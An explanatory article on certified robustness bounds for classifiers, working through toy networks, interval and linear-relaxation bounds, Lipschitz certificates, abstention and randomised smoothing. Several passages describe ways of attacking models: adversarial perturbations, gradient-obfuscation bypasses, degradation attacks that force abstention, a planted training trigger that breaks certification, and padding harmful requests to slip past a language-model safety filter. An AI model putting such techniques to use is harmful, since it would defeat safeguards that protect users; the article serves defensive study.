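# Whether certified robustness bounds can show that a model's output is stable under small input changes

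## What it means for an output to be stable, and what a certificate states

A robustness certificate is a guarantee that a machine-learning model's output stays the same for every input within a given distance of one particular input. Some certificates are mathematical proofs, and others are statistical statements with a known error rate, often one in a thousand. Researchers developed them after finding that changes too small for a person to see could make accurate image-recognition systems give absurd answers.

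Such a guarantee is most interesting when an output is surprising. Suppose a model reads a medical scan and reports a rare disease. The report may reflect what is in the scan, or it may be an artefact, an output that the model would not have produced from the clean input (the scan before any noise or tampering). The doctor has only the observed input, the scan the model received. Whether a certificate helps the doctor depends on exactly what it states.

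### Scores, margins and distances

A classifier f is a model that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It computes a score for each class and returns the class with the highest score. We write f(x) for the class that f returns for input x. The margin is the predicted class's score minus the next-highest score. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the margin is zero, meaning that the top two classes tie.

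A computer stores an image as a list of numbers that give the brightness of each pixel. A perturbation is any change to the list, whether it comes from random noise or from an attacker. A norm measures the size of a perturbation. The L2 norm is its ordinary length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any one number.

A toy classifier illustrates how these ideas relate. It takes images of four pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and has two classes, "cat" and "dog". The cat score is twice the sum of pixels one and three, and the dog score is twice the sum of pixels two and four.

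| Perturbation | Resulting input | L2 size | L-infinity size | Cat score | Dog score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60, 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| One pixel moves by 0.10 | 0.50, 0.50, 0.70, 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| All four move by 0.05 | 0.55, 0.55, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 2.4 | 2.4 |
| All four move by 0.10 | 0.50, 0.60, 0.60, 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2.2 | 2.6 |

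The clean image has a margin of 0.4. Changing one pixel by 0.10 halves the margin, while changing all four pixels by 0.05 in the worst directions, which has the same L2 length, reduces it to zero. In the L-infinity norm, the one-pixel change is twice as large as the four-pixel change. A stated distance therefore means little without the norm. Each image in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs, has 3,072 numbers, and changing every one by 8/255, a common L-infinity limit, gives an L2 length of about 1.74.

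The Lipschitz constant of a function is the most its output can change per unit of change in its input. The toy margin has a Lipschitz constant of 4 in the L2 norm. Dividing the clean image's margin of 0.4 by 4 gives 0.10, which is the exact distance from that image to the decision boundary.

### Adversarial examples and random noise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately and slightly altered to change a model's output. The US standards agency NIST (2025) traces early attacks of this kind to 1988, and by 2004 researchers had shown that they worked against simple spam filters. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) showed that deep neural networks, the layered models behind modern image recognition, were also vulnerable. The researchers searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network assign it a wrong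 class they had chosen, and they succeeded for every image and network they tried. They made AlexNet, a leading classifier of the time, label a range of unrelated pictures "ostrich", with an average distortion of about 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1. Some of their altered images also fooled networks trained on different data.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) explains how small input changes can have a large effect. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of n input numbers, and the average size of a weight is m. An attacker who moves every input by ε, each in the direction that lowers the score, lowers it by ε × m × n. The L-infinity size of the perturbation stays at ε however large n becomes, but its effect grows with n. The toy margin has four weights of size 2, so a shift of 0.05 per pixel lowers it by 0.05 × 2 × 4 = 0.4. With 4,000 pixels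 and weights of the same size, a shift of 0.00005 per pixel would lower it by the same amount, and that shift is far smaller than the 1/255 step in which digital images usually store brightness.

Random noise rarely lines up with the weights in this way, and most of its effects cancel. In tests by Szegedy and colleagues, three small networks misread 2.0 to 2.1% of unaltered test images of handwritten digits. Random noise of about 0.06 per pixel raised the error rate to between 2.2 and 2.6%, while perturbations of about the same size, chosen to fool a particular network, raised that network's error rate to 100%. When noise was strong enough to make the digits hardly readable, about half were still classified correctly.

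In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) calculated that if the decision boundary is nearly flat, a perturbation in a random direction must be about √d times as long as the worst-case one to change the output, where d is the number of input values. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) had earlier calculated a factor of at least 15 for a linear classifier with 2,500 input values, in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. An attacker who can choose the worst perturbation within a random one per cent of the dimensions needs only about ten times the minimum length.

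A guarantee against every perturbation up to some length also covers random noise up to that length. Tests with random noise give no such guarantee, because a classifier can keep its answer through thousands of trials and still change it under a chosen perturbation of the same length.

### Why surviving known attacks proved too little

Researchers soon proposed defences, and most tested them by attacking them. Such tests have a poor record. Attackers usually follow the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input raises the model's error fastest. Many defences added a step that made the gradient useless, so the usual attacks failed even though adversarial examples still existed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a single conference, excluding two others that came with proofs, and found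 that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partly, by replacing the obstructing step with a smooth approximation and by using similar techniques.

Even a test that looks competent and uses adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for the defence being tested, can miss an attack that works. By 2020 nearly all new defences had faced adaptive attacks. Yet in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences they examined. They chose the thirteen to illustrate different strategies, so the result does not estimate how many defences fail overall.

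A recent defence follows the same pattern. It gives each class a decoy class, steers altered inputs into the decoy, and then translates the decoy back into the true class. AutoAttack, the standard suite of attacks, is designed only to push the true class out of first place. If the decoy takes that place, the model's final answer is still correct. On CIFAR-10, with an L-infinity limit of 8/255, the defended model kept 58.61% accuracy under AutoAttack. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, attacked the true class and its decoy together, and accuracy fell to 29.52%. Small image changes also mislead current leading commercial models that combine vision and language. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, call the robustness of machine vision largely unsolved.

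Athalye and colleagues explained this history by noting that one successful attack breaks a defence, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can succeed. Attack tests cannot show this, however many a model passes. Certificates are intended to show it.

### The formal statement

Certificates concern a property called local robustness. A classifier f is locally robust at an input x, within distance r, if

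for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r, f(x′) = f(x),

where ‖x′ − x‖ is the size of the difference in the chosen norm. A certificate is a guarantee that this condition holds, and r is the certified radius.

The certified radius is usually smaller than the true radius, which is the distance from x to the nearest input with a different output. In the toy example, the output stays "cat" for every perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.10, so the true radius is 0.10. A method that could only prove that the Lipschitz constant is at most 5, when it is actually 4, would certify a radius of 0.4 / 5 = 0.08. An attack that stopped searching too early might find no "dog" closer than 0.12. *SoK* (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), a survey of the field, describes attacks as overestimating robustness and proofs as underestimating it.

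A certification method is sound if it never certifies an unstable output, and complete if it certifies every stable one. Complete methods become too slow on large networks, so most methods used in practice are incomplete, and an output they fail to certify may still be stable. Statistical methods are sound except for their stated error rate. The best-known of these, randomised smoothing, builds a smoothed model that returns the base classifier's most common answer over many noisy copies of the input. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed model.

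Every certificate also assumes a threat model, the set of perturbations that an attacker or nature can make. For the certificates above, this set is everything within distance r, and the attacker may know everything about the classifier. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees can change many pixels by a lot, so a small radius in either norm will generally not cover it.

For a whole model, researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the model classifies correctly and that have a certificate at a given radius. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 test images right and a method certifies 700 of those, certified accuracy is 70%. The method may well certify some of the 100 wrong answers too. Those certificates are just as valid, but they do not count towards certified accuracy.

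### Four claims that are easy to confuse

A doctor, or anyone else, who has an observed input, the model's output and a certificate of radius r may be tempted to conclude more than the certificate states.

A certificate states that the model's output is stable near a particular input. This assumes only that the certification method is sound.

If an input is certified at radius r and was perturbed by no more than r, the clean input would have given the same output. This is because the clean input lies within r of the observed one, where the output cannot change. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, prove this for models that check each input as it arrives and decline to answer when the check fails. They write that an input which passes "is not an adversarial example", which means only that an attacker limited to perturbations of size at most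 r did not change the answer. Whether attackers are limited in this way has to be established separately.

A certificate is not evidence that nobody tampered with the input. Small tampering can leave the output unchanged, and large tampering can move the input into a region where a different output is stable. In the last row of the table, for example, the attacker has moved the image by 0.20 and the answer is now "dog". The margin is again 0.4, so the altered image gets a certificate of just under 0.10, the same as the clean one. The central point of *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) is that a certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with another class, and that both clean and attacked inputs can have a certificate.

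A certificate does not show that the output is correct. A classifier that answers "cat" to every image is completely stable, but most of its answers are wrong. Cullen and colleagues use a constant classifier of this sort as their example. Stability and correctness are confused partly because of how researchers test. Li and colleagues define certification relative to the true label of a test image, so a certified answer in their benchmark is correct by definition. Nobody has the true label when a model is in use. The problem is worse for an out-of-distribution input, one unlike those the model learned from. A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" has to give one of those labels to a picture of a lorry, and it may do so with a wide margin. A correct answer can also lack a certificate, since an unaltered image may lie close to the decision boundary.

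Researchers who accept these definitions still disagree about what certificates are good for. Mangal and colleagues, among others, hold that a proof shows no perturbation smaller than its radius can change the output, and that this guarantee is worth having. Those who favour randomised smoothing accept a small error rate and a changed model in return for guarantees on networks too large for most proofs. Cullen and colleagues respond that a certificate offers little security by itself, because an altered input can also receive one. Others prefer strong attacks and sensitivity estimates, which guarantee nothing but can be applied to the models people actually use.

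## The case that a proof clears an output of small perturbations

Mangal and colleagues argue that certificates can end the contest between attackers and defenders, because a proof covers every perturbation within its radius, including those from attacks not yet invented. Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, give an example of what attack tests can miss. They attacked a small network's classification of a handwritten eight with 200 gradient steps and ten random restarts, changing no pixel by more than 0.1. The network still answered "eight". An exhaustive search over the same perturbations then found one that the network read as a "two".

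Mangal and colleagues derive two guarantees from certificates, one about a single answer, such as the doctor's surprising diagnosis, and one about a model's accuracy over many inputs. Both need a certifier, a procedure that takes an input and a radius and reports whether it can prove that the output is stable within that radius. Most certifiers compute a lower bound on the margin, a number that the margin cannot fall below anywhere within the radius. If the lower bound is positive, the predicted class keeps the highest score throughout, so the output cannot change, but a negative lower bound does not show whether the output can change.

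### A network small enough to check by hand

Neural networks alternate between weighted sums and a simple non-linear step. The most common such step is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The following network has two inputs, two ReLU units and two classes, A and B:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

A's score is h1 and B's is h2, so A's margin is h1 − h2. At the input (1, 0.5), the sums inside the ReLUs are 1.5 and 0.5. Both are positive, so the ReLUs leave them unchanged and the network outputs A with a margin of 1.

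An attacker can change each input by up to e (an L-infinity limit). While both sums stay positive, the margin is (x1 + x2) − (x1 − x2) = 2·x2, so the attacker's best move is to lower x2. The margin reaches zero when x2 falls from 0.5 to 0. If the attacker makes the second sum negative instead, h2 is zero and the margin is x1 + x2, which is positive for every e up to 0.5. The true radius is therefore 0.5. Nobody can work through a network with thousands of units this way, so certifiers follow fixed recipes, which differ in how much computation they need and how much of the true radius they can certify.

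### Interval bound propagation

The method that needs the least computation replaces every number in the network with a range that is certain to contain it. At e = 0.2, x1 lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and x2 between 0.3 and 0.7. The first sum then lies between 1.1 and 1.9, and the second between 0.1 and 0.9. Both ranges are positive, so the ReLUs don't change them. The margin is smallest when h1 is at the bottom of its range and h2 at the top, which gives 1.1 − 0.9 = 0.2. This is positive, so the method certifies the answer A at radius 0.2.

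For any e up to 0.25, the same steps give a margin of at least (1.5 − 2e) − (0.5 + 2e) = 1 − 4e. This lower bound reaches zero at e = 0.25, so intervals certify only half of the true radius. The bound is loose because it combines the lowest h1 with the highest h2. The first requires x1 at its minimum and the second requires x1 at its maximum, so no single input can produce both. The ranges don't reflect that the two units share their inputs, and in a deep network this can make the bounds looser with every layer.

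For a full-sized layer, Gowal and colleagues store each range as a centre c and a half-width w. A layer with weights W and offsets b turns these into a new centre Wc + b and a new half-width |W|w, where |W| is W without its minus signs. ReLU is then applied to both ends of each range. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice. Gowal and colleagues also tighten the last step by bounding the difference between two scores directly, since separate ranges would again ignore the inputs the scores share. Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020), in *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, use the same step to prove that a classifier's confidence stays low around an out-of-distribution input.

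### Linear relaxation

At e = 0.3, the first sum lies between 0.9 and 2.1, and the second between −0.1 and 1.1. The intervals now give a lower bound on the margin of 0.9 − 1.1 = −0.2, which is too low to prove the output stable, although the true minimum is 0.4.

Linear relaxation does better because it keeps a formula in x1 and x2 where intervals keep only a range. The difficulty is the ReLU, whose graph bends at zero. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, distinguish three cases, using a lower bound l and an upper bound u on the sum z that enters a unit. If l is at least zero, the unit's output is exactly z. If u is at most zero, the output is exactly zero. If the range contains both signs, the unit is called unstable, and the method encloses the bent graph between straight lines. The upper line joins the two ends of the graph:

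ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l) / (u − l).

Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, so a program can search that range for the best α.

In the small network at e = 0.3, the first unit is stable, so h1 equals x1 + x2. The second is unstable, with l = −0.1 and u = 1.1. A high h2 reduces the margin, so the proof needs the upper line, h2 ≤ (11/12)(x1 − x2 + 0.1). Putting both into the margin gives

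h1 − h2 ≥ (x1 + x2) − (11/12)(x1 − x2 + 0.1) = x1/12 + 23·x2/12 − 11/120.

Most of x1 has cancelled, and interval bounds discard the information needed for this cancellation. Both remaining coefficients are positive, so the formula is smallest when the inputs are smallest, at x1 = 0.7 and x2 = 0.2. Its value there is 0.35, so the method certifies the answer. The result is below the true minimum of 0.4 because the line slightly overestimates h2. Repeating the calculation for other limits e between 0.25 and 0.5 gives a lower bound of 1.25 − 3e, so linear relaxation certifies radii up to about 0.42.

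*Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) applies this idea to deep networks with a method called CROWN. It starts from the margin and works backwards, replacing each layer's units with their lines until only the inputs remain. For an L-infinity limit, the minimum of the final formula can be calculated without a search. It is the value at the centre minus e times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values, which in the example is 0.95 − 0.3 × 2 = 0.35. CROWN also works for networks with smooth activation functions instead of ReLUs. In 2018 it took about a minute on one processor core for a network with more than 10,000 units.

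### Branch and bound

At e = 0.45, linear relaxation also fails, with a lower bound of −0.10. Branch and bound can still complete the proof by splitting the problem at an unstable unit. In the small network, only the second unit is unstable, so there are two cases.

- If x1 − x2 is zero or more, then h2 = x1 − x2 and the margin is 2·x2. Since x2 is at least 0.05, the margin is at least 0.10.
- If x1 − x2 is negative, then h2 = 0 and the margin is x1 + x2. Since x1 is at least 0.55 and x2 at least 0.05, the margin is at least 0.60.

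Every allowed input falls under one of these cases, so the margin is at least 0.10 throughout, and that is also the true minimum.

The figure of 0.60 is lower than it needs to be, because x2 is greater than x1 in that case, so both exceed 0.55 and the margin exceeds 1.1. Fast bounding methods such as CROWN could not use the condition that defines a case. Wang and colleagues built these conditions into the bounds. On a common set of test problems, their verifier was up to a thousand times faster than verifiers that used a general-purpose solver for each case.

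A larger network needs many splits. The procedure computes a lower bound for each case, discards the case if the bound is positive, and otherwise splits it again at another unstable unit. Once a case has no unstable units left, the network is linear within it and the case can be solved exactly, so branch and bound is complete. The procedure also tests actual inputs along the way, as *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2017) explains, and stops with a counterexample if one has a negative margin. Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues (2019) showed in *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* that several earlier verifiers were special cases of this procedure.

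Complete verification takes a lot of computation, because each split can double the number of cases. Fifty unstable units could produce 2^50 cases, about a million billion, although a good verifier discards most of them early. Li and colleagues note that exact verification is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. If none does, no fast method can be guaranteed to certify even a fixed fraction of the radius that an exact method would find.

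### Lipschitz bounds

Lipschitz certification avoids most of the computation for each new input by using a single number L, an upper bound on the margin's Lipschitz constant. As in the four-pixel example, dividing an output's margin by L gives a certified radius.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, derive L layer by layer for the L2 norm. A layer of weighted sums multiplies the distance between two inputs by at most its operator norm, the largest factor by which the weight matrix lengthens any vector. A ReLU never moves two numbers further apart. Layers act one after another, so their factors multiply. For the final layer, they subtract the rival class's weights from the predicted class's weights and take the length of the result.

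The first layer of the small network has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so it multiplies the length of every vector by √2. The final subtraction has weights (1, −1), whose length is also √2. The product of the two is 2, so a margin of 1 gives a certified L2 radius of 0.5. This radius is exact because the nearest input with a margin of zero is (1, 0), at a distance of 0.5.

The result depends on bounding the margin as a whole. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) first presents a simpler version, which assumes that the predicted score falls and the rival score rises, each at its maximum rate. In the small network each score has a Lipschitz constant of √2, so the margin could change at a rate of 2√2 and the certified radius would drop to 0.35. However, no perturbation can move both scores in opposite directions at their maximum rates.

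Using one constant for the whole network can also give too small a radius at some inputs. At the input (0, 1), the margin is again 1, so the certified radius is again 0.5. The true radius there is 0.71, because the second unit outputs zero nearby and the margin changes at a rate of only √2.

In deep networks, the greater problem is usually multiplying the layer norms together. Each layer stretches certain directions most, and these rarely line up from one layer to the next, but the product is calculated as if they always did. *Lipschitz-Margin Training* (Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama, 2018) found that, for an ordinarily trained network, the product was about 40 times the steepest slope the researchers could find anywhere. Using the steepest slope near each input instead would have reduced the figure by only a further factor of 1.13. *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks* (Delattre and Cao,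 2025) describes a network of 110 linear layers whose true Lipschitz constant is about 235, while the product of its layer norms is about ten billion.

An L2 certificate also implies an L-infinity certificate with a smaller radius. If a model has two inputs and each changes by at most e, the L2 length of the change is at most e√2. The table uses this bound to compare the four methods' lower bounds on the margin at (1, 0.5).

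| Method | e = 0.2 | e = 0.3 | e = 0.45 | Certifies up to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.80 | 0.25 |
| Product of layer norms | 0.43 | 0.15 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| Linear relaxation | 0.60 | 0.35 | −0.10 | 0.42 |
| Branch and bound (exact) | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

The Lipschitz bound would be much weaker under L-infinity limits on real images, because the conversion factor for a CIFAR-10 image is √3,072, or about 55, instead of 1.4.

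The main advantage of Lipschitz bounds is speed. A program can compute L once, after training, and each later check needs little more than a subtraction and a comparison. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson certified answers on the 10,000 images of the CIFAR-10 test set in under half a second, whereas a method based on linear relaxation took about 42 minutes. All such results assume that the program implements the mathematics correctly, and Tobler and colleagues found errors in the certifier that Leino and colleagues used.

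### From the observed input back to the clean one

Mangal and colleagues describe a model that, in use, runs a certifier on each input x. If the certifier proves that the output is stable within distance r of x, the model returns f(x). If not, it abstains, either giving no answer or passing the input to a person. Their inference-time theorem, which has a short proof, states that whenever such a model answers, an attacker who can perturb inputs by at most r has not changed the answer.

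1. The model answered, and the certifier is sound. So f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r.
2. The attacker began with some clean input x″ and moved it by at most r, so ‖x − x″‖ ≤ r.
3. Distance is the same in both directions, so ‖x″ − x‖ ≤ r. The clean input x″ is therefore one of the inputs in step 1, and f(x″) = f(x).

The proof is useful to the doctor because it doesn't use the clean input. It also doesn't depend on whether the disturbance was random noise or an attack, or on how the attack worked.

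Suppose the small network receives (1, 0.5) and the attacker can change each input by at most 0.3. The clean input could be any point with x1 between 0.7 and 1.3 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.8. Linear relaxation has shown that the margin is at least 0.35 everywhere in that box, so the network would have output A whichever point the attacker started from.

Step 3 relies on distance being symmetric, which it is not in some threat models. Suppose an attacker can change each input by up to 10 per cent of its clean value and lowers 1.00 to 0.90. A certifier that allows for changes of 10 per cent around the observed 0.90 covers values only up to 0.99, so it misses the clean input. The certifier has to cover every input that the attacker could have changed into the observed one, and these may differ from the inputs that the attacker could reach from the observed one.

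Delattre and Cao describe a defence for language models against an attacker who can add up to d word fragments to a harmful request to get it past a safety filter. Undoing this change requires removing fragments rather than adding them, so the defence runs the filter on versions of the request with up to d fragments erased. One of these is the original request, so if the filter would have caught the original, the defence catches the altered version too.

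The argument depends more on step 2, because that step assumes the limit on the attacker. If the attacker could move each input by 0.7, the observed (1, 0.5) might have come from (1, −0.2). At that point the two sums are 0.8 and 1.2, the margin is −0.4, and the network outputs B. The certificate at (1, 0.5) is still valid, but it no longer shows what the network would have output for the clean input.

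Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that real attackers need not respect such limits. They defend the limits as a minimum requirement, arguing that a model used where security matters should at least withstand changes too small for people to notice. They also point out that nobody has a formal definition of when two images mean the same thing. A second model could judge the similarity, but an attacker might fool both models at once. A distance is a cruder measure, but a proof can use it. This is a good argument for small norms as a starting point, but the doctor would still need separate evidence that any particular disturbance was small.

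### Abstention and failed checks

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson add an abstention class to the network. To compute its score, they add to each rival class's score the most that the predicted class's margin over that rival could shrink within the radius, then take the highest total. In the small network with an L2 radius of 0.3, the rival score is 0.5 and the margin can shrink by at most 2 × 0.3 = 0.6, so the abstention score is 1.1. The network outputs A because A's score of 1.5 is higher. With a radius of 0.6, the abstention score rises to 1.7 and the network abstains.

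Some abstention is unavoidable because any classifier that uses more than one class has a decision boundary, and inputs close to it cannot be stable. In a network that abstains in this way, a band without answers separates the classes. If two inputs have certificates of radius r and different answers, they must lie more than 2r apart. Otherwise the point halfway between them would be within r of both and would need both answers.

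A failed check does not show whether the input was tampered with. The lower bound may have been too loose, as when intervals failed at e = 0.3 on an output that was stable up to 0.5. An exact certifier removes this possibility, but its failures show only that some input within r has a different output, and that input may not be the clean one.

An attacker can exploit this to make the model abstain. Suppose the clean input is (1, 0.5), the attacker can change each coordinate by up to 0.3, and the model runs an exact check on each input at that same radius. The clean input passes, since its true radius is 0.5. The attacker then lowers x2 by 0.3, which gives (1, 0.2). The network still answers A, with a margin of 0.4, but the check now covers values of x2 down to −0.1, where the answer is B, so the model abstains. A clean input is safe from this attack only if its true radius is more than twice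 the attacker's limit, because the attacker can move the input by the full limit and the check then covers the same distance beyond that.

In *Degradation Attacks on Certifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2022), Leino, Zhang and colleagues describe such attacks and use them successfully against leading certified defences. They conclude that any defence based on checking local robustness is inherently over-cautious, whether or not the check is complete. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) reports a related attack, in which someone plants a hidden trigger during training that later makes certification fail on most images containing it. Neither kind of attack contradicts the inference-time theorem, which concerns only the answers the model gives. But an attacker who cannot change a diagnosis may still be able to stop the model from giving it, and the doctor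 cannot treat an abstention as a sign that the unusual finding was false.

### A lower bound on accuracy under attack

The other guarantee applies before the model goes into use. Testers take clean inputs with known labels and measure certified accuracy at radius r. Mangal and colleagues prove that, however an attacker perturbs inputs from the same source by up to r, the model's accuracy cannot fall below its certified accuracy:

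certified accuracy on clean inputs ≤ accuracy on perturbed inputs.

Here the model always answers, and the certificate is centred on the clean input. If an attacker moves a correctly classified, certified input by at most r, the certificate guarantees that the model's answer stays the same. The correct label also stays the same by assumption, so the answer is still correct. The model may misclassify every input without a certificate, but those inputs don't count towards certified accuracy. Averaging over all inputs gives the theorem.

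Leino, Wang and Fredrikson measured a certified accuracy of 58.4% for one of their networks on CIFAR-10, at an L2 radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Under a standard gradient attack with the same limit, the network's accuracy was 69.2%. Its accuracy against the best possible attack on those images must therefore lie between the two figures. A better attack could lower the upper figure, and a tighter proof could raise the lower one.

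A test set gives only an estimate of certified accuracy on new inputs. Mangal and colleagues point to Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result on sampling error, as a way to bound the error in this estimate. With 10,000 independent test images, we can be 95% confident that the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy by no more than about 1.2 percentage points. This bound holds only if future inputs come from the same source as the test images, so it does not cover out-of-distribution inputs.

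The assumption about labels, called separation, requires that natural inputs with different correct labels be at least 2r apart and that the correct label stay the same everywhere within r of a natural input. Without it, an attacker could use a permitted change to turn an input of one class into an input of another, and a model that kept its old answer would be wrong. Mangal and colleagues cite measurements on standard image datasets suggesting that differently labelled images are far enough apart at the usual radii.

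Separation between classes is a less natural assumption for some tasks. *Relaxing Local Robustness* (Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) discusses images that show two subjects, where either label is defensible and a strict gap between the classes serves no purpose. A medical task could violate the assumption more seriously if an early sign of disease altered a scan by less than 2r. The inference-time theorem does not depend on separation, because it compares the model's answer only with the model's answer on the clean input. It is also the more relevant guarantee for the doctor, because certified accuracy is an average over many scans and may well not describe an unusual output.

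### Training a network so that proofs succeed

Proofs often fail on networks that weren't trained for certification. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson also trained a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary methods, and their method could certify none of its answers at a radius of 36/255. Exact methods can certify more answers, but Mangal and colleagues note that the best of them could take up to five minutes per input on a small network. They conclude that certification is mainly useful when the network has been trained for it.

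Such training rewards the network for being easy to certify. Leino, Wang and Fredrikson treat abstention as a class that is never correct, so training penalises the network for any answer it cannot certify. Gowal and colleagues use interval bounds to calculate the worst scores a perturbation could produce, and penalise the network for those. They start with a radius of zero and raise it slowly, because training is unstable otherwise. Intervals are loose on ordinary networks, but networks trained this way adapt until the intervals become tight. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with an L-infinity limit of 0.1, Gowal and colleagues verified a correct and stable answer for all but 2.23% of test images, compared with a previous best of 3.67%.

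This weakens the objection that fast methods are too loose to be useful, but it raises the question of what the network gives up in return. Tsuzuku and colleagues point out that if training requires an extremely large radius, the best solution is a constant function, like the classifier that answers "cat" to every image. Mangal and colleagues reply that a trade-off is not inevitable at moderate radii. If differently labelled inputs are at least 2r apart, a classifier can in principle place its boundary midway between them and use the distance to that boundary as its margin. Such a classifier makes no errors on those inputs and has a Lipschitz constant of 1. Its margin equals its true radius, so dividing the margin by the Lipschitz constant gives the exact radius. The small network comes close to this around (1, 0.5), where the margin is always twice the distance to the boundary.

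Such a function exists, but training may not find it. Mangal and colleagues accept that approximating it takes a larger network than robustness alone requires, and that it is difficult to enlarge a network while keeping its Lipschitz bound tight. In experiments by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, the certifiable network correctly classified 77.0% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images, compared with 85.7% for the ordinarily trained network.

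## The case for statistical certificates of a noise-averaged model

Bound propagation and Lipschitz certificates are computed from a network's weights and usually need a network trained for the purpose. Randomised smoothing only requires running the model many times. Its advocates accept a small chance that a certificate is wrong, and a guarantee that covers a new model built around the original rather than the original itself.

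The smoothed model g returns the most common answer that the base model f, the original one, gives over many noisy copies of an input x. The noise is usually Gaussian, which means that each input number changes by an independent, bell-curved random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. In symbols,

g(x) = the class c for which the probability that f(x + noise) = c is largest.

The smoothed model can be stable even where f is not. A small change to x shifts the distribution of noisy copies only a little, so the new distribution overlaps most of the old one. The share of votes for each class therefore changes gradually, however abruptly f changes.

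### From differential privacy to an exact radius

Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, used this idea to build the first certified defence for networks large enough for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Differential privacy is a way of adding randomness to database queries so that changing one record barely affects the answers. Lecuyer and colleagues treat an image as the database and its pixels as the records. A randomised model M has the property they need if, for any two inputs x and x′ within the permitted distance and any set S of outputs,

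P(M(x) is in S) ≤ e^a × P(M(x′) is in S) + b,

where a and b are small numbers that describe how strong the guarantee is. The average score of each class then obeys the same limit. No permitted perturbation can change the answer if the top class's average score is more than e^(2a) times the runner-up's, plus (1 + e^a) × b. With a = 0.5, b = 0.01 and a runner-up score of 0.20, the top score has to exceed 0.57.

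This test is valid but stricter than necessary. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter's *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) derives the largest radius that can be certified from the vote shares alone. Their result is now the standard form of the method.

### Why the worst case is a half-space

Suppose the base model f answers A on a share p of the noisy copies of x. If an attacker moves x by δ, every noisy copy also moves by δ. To certify the answer, we need to know how far A's share could fall. The method uses only f's outputs, so the certificate has to hold for every model that answers A on a share p of the original copies. Cohen and colleagues therefore look for the worst such model, the one that answers A on the smallest share of the shifted copies.

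This worst model has to answer A on enough points to make up p of the old cloud, and it should pick the points that count least in the new one. What matters for each point z is how dense the new cloud is there compared with the old cloud. For Gaussian noise this ratio is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

which depends only on how far z lies in the direction of the attack. The points furthest behind x have the lowest ratio. The worst model answers A on those points first and works forward until it has used up its share p. Its "A" region is then everything on one side of a flat boundary at right angles to δ, which mathematicians call a half-space. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing the best statistical test, shows that no other region gives A a smaller share of the new cloud.

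Only one dimension now matters. Let Φ(t) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below t, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse, so that Φ⁻¹(0.84) is about 1. The flat boundary lies a distance σ × Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of x. Once the cloud has moved towards it by ‖δ‖, A's share is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ ).

A keeps a majority as long as this is more than one half, which gives the certified L2 radius:

R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

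For example, if 84% of the copies vote for A, the boundary is about one σ away. Moving the input by half a σ leaves A with at least 69% of the votes, and moving it by a full σ could bring A down to 50%.

This formula assumes that all the other votes go to a single other class. If the runner-up's share p_B is known, the radius is (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)), which can be much larger when there are many classes. For example, if the top class gets 60% of the votes and the next gets 10%, the radius is 0.77σ instead of 0.25σ.

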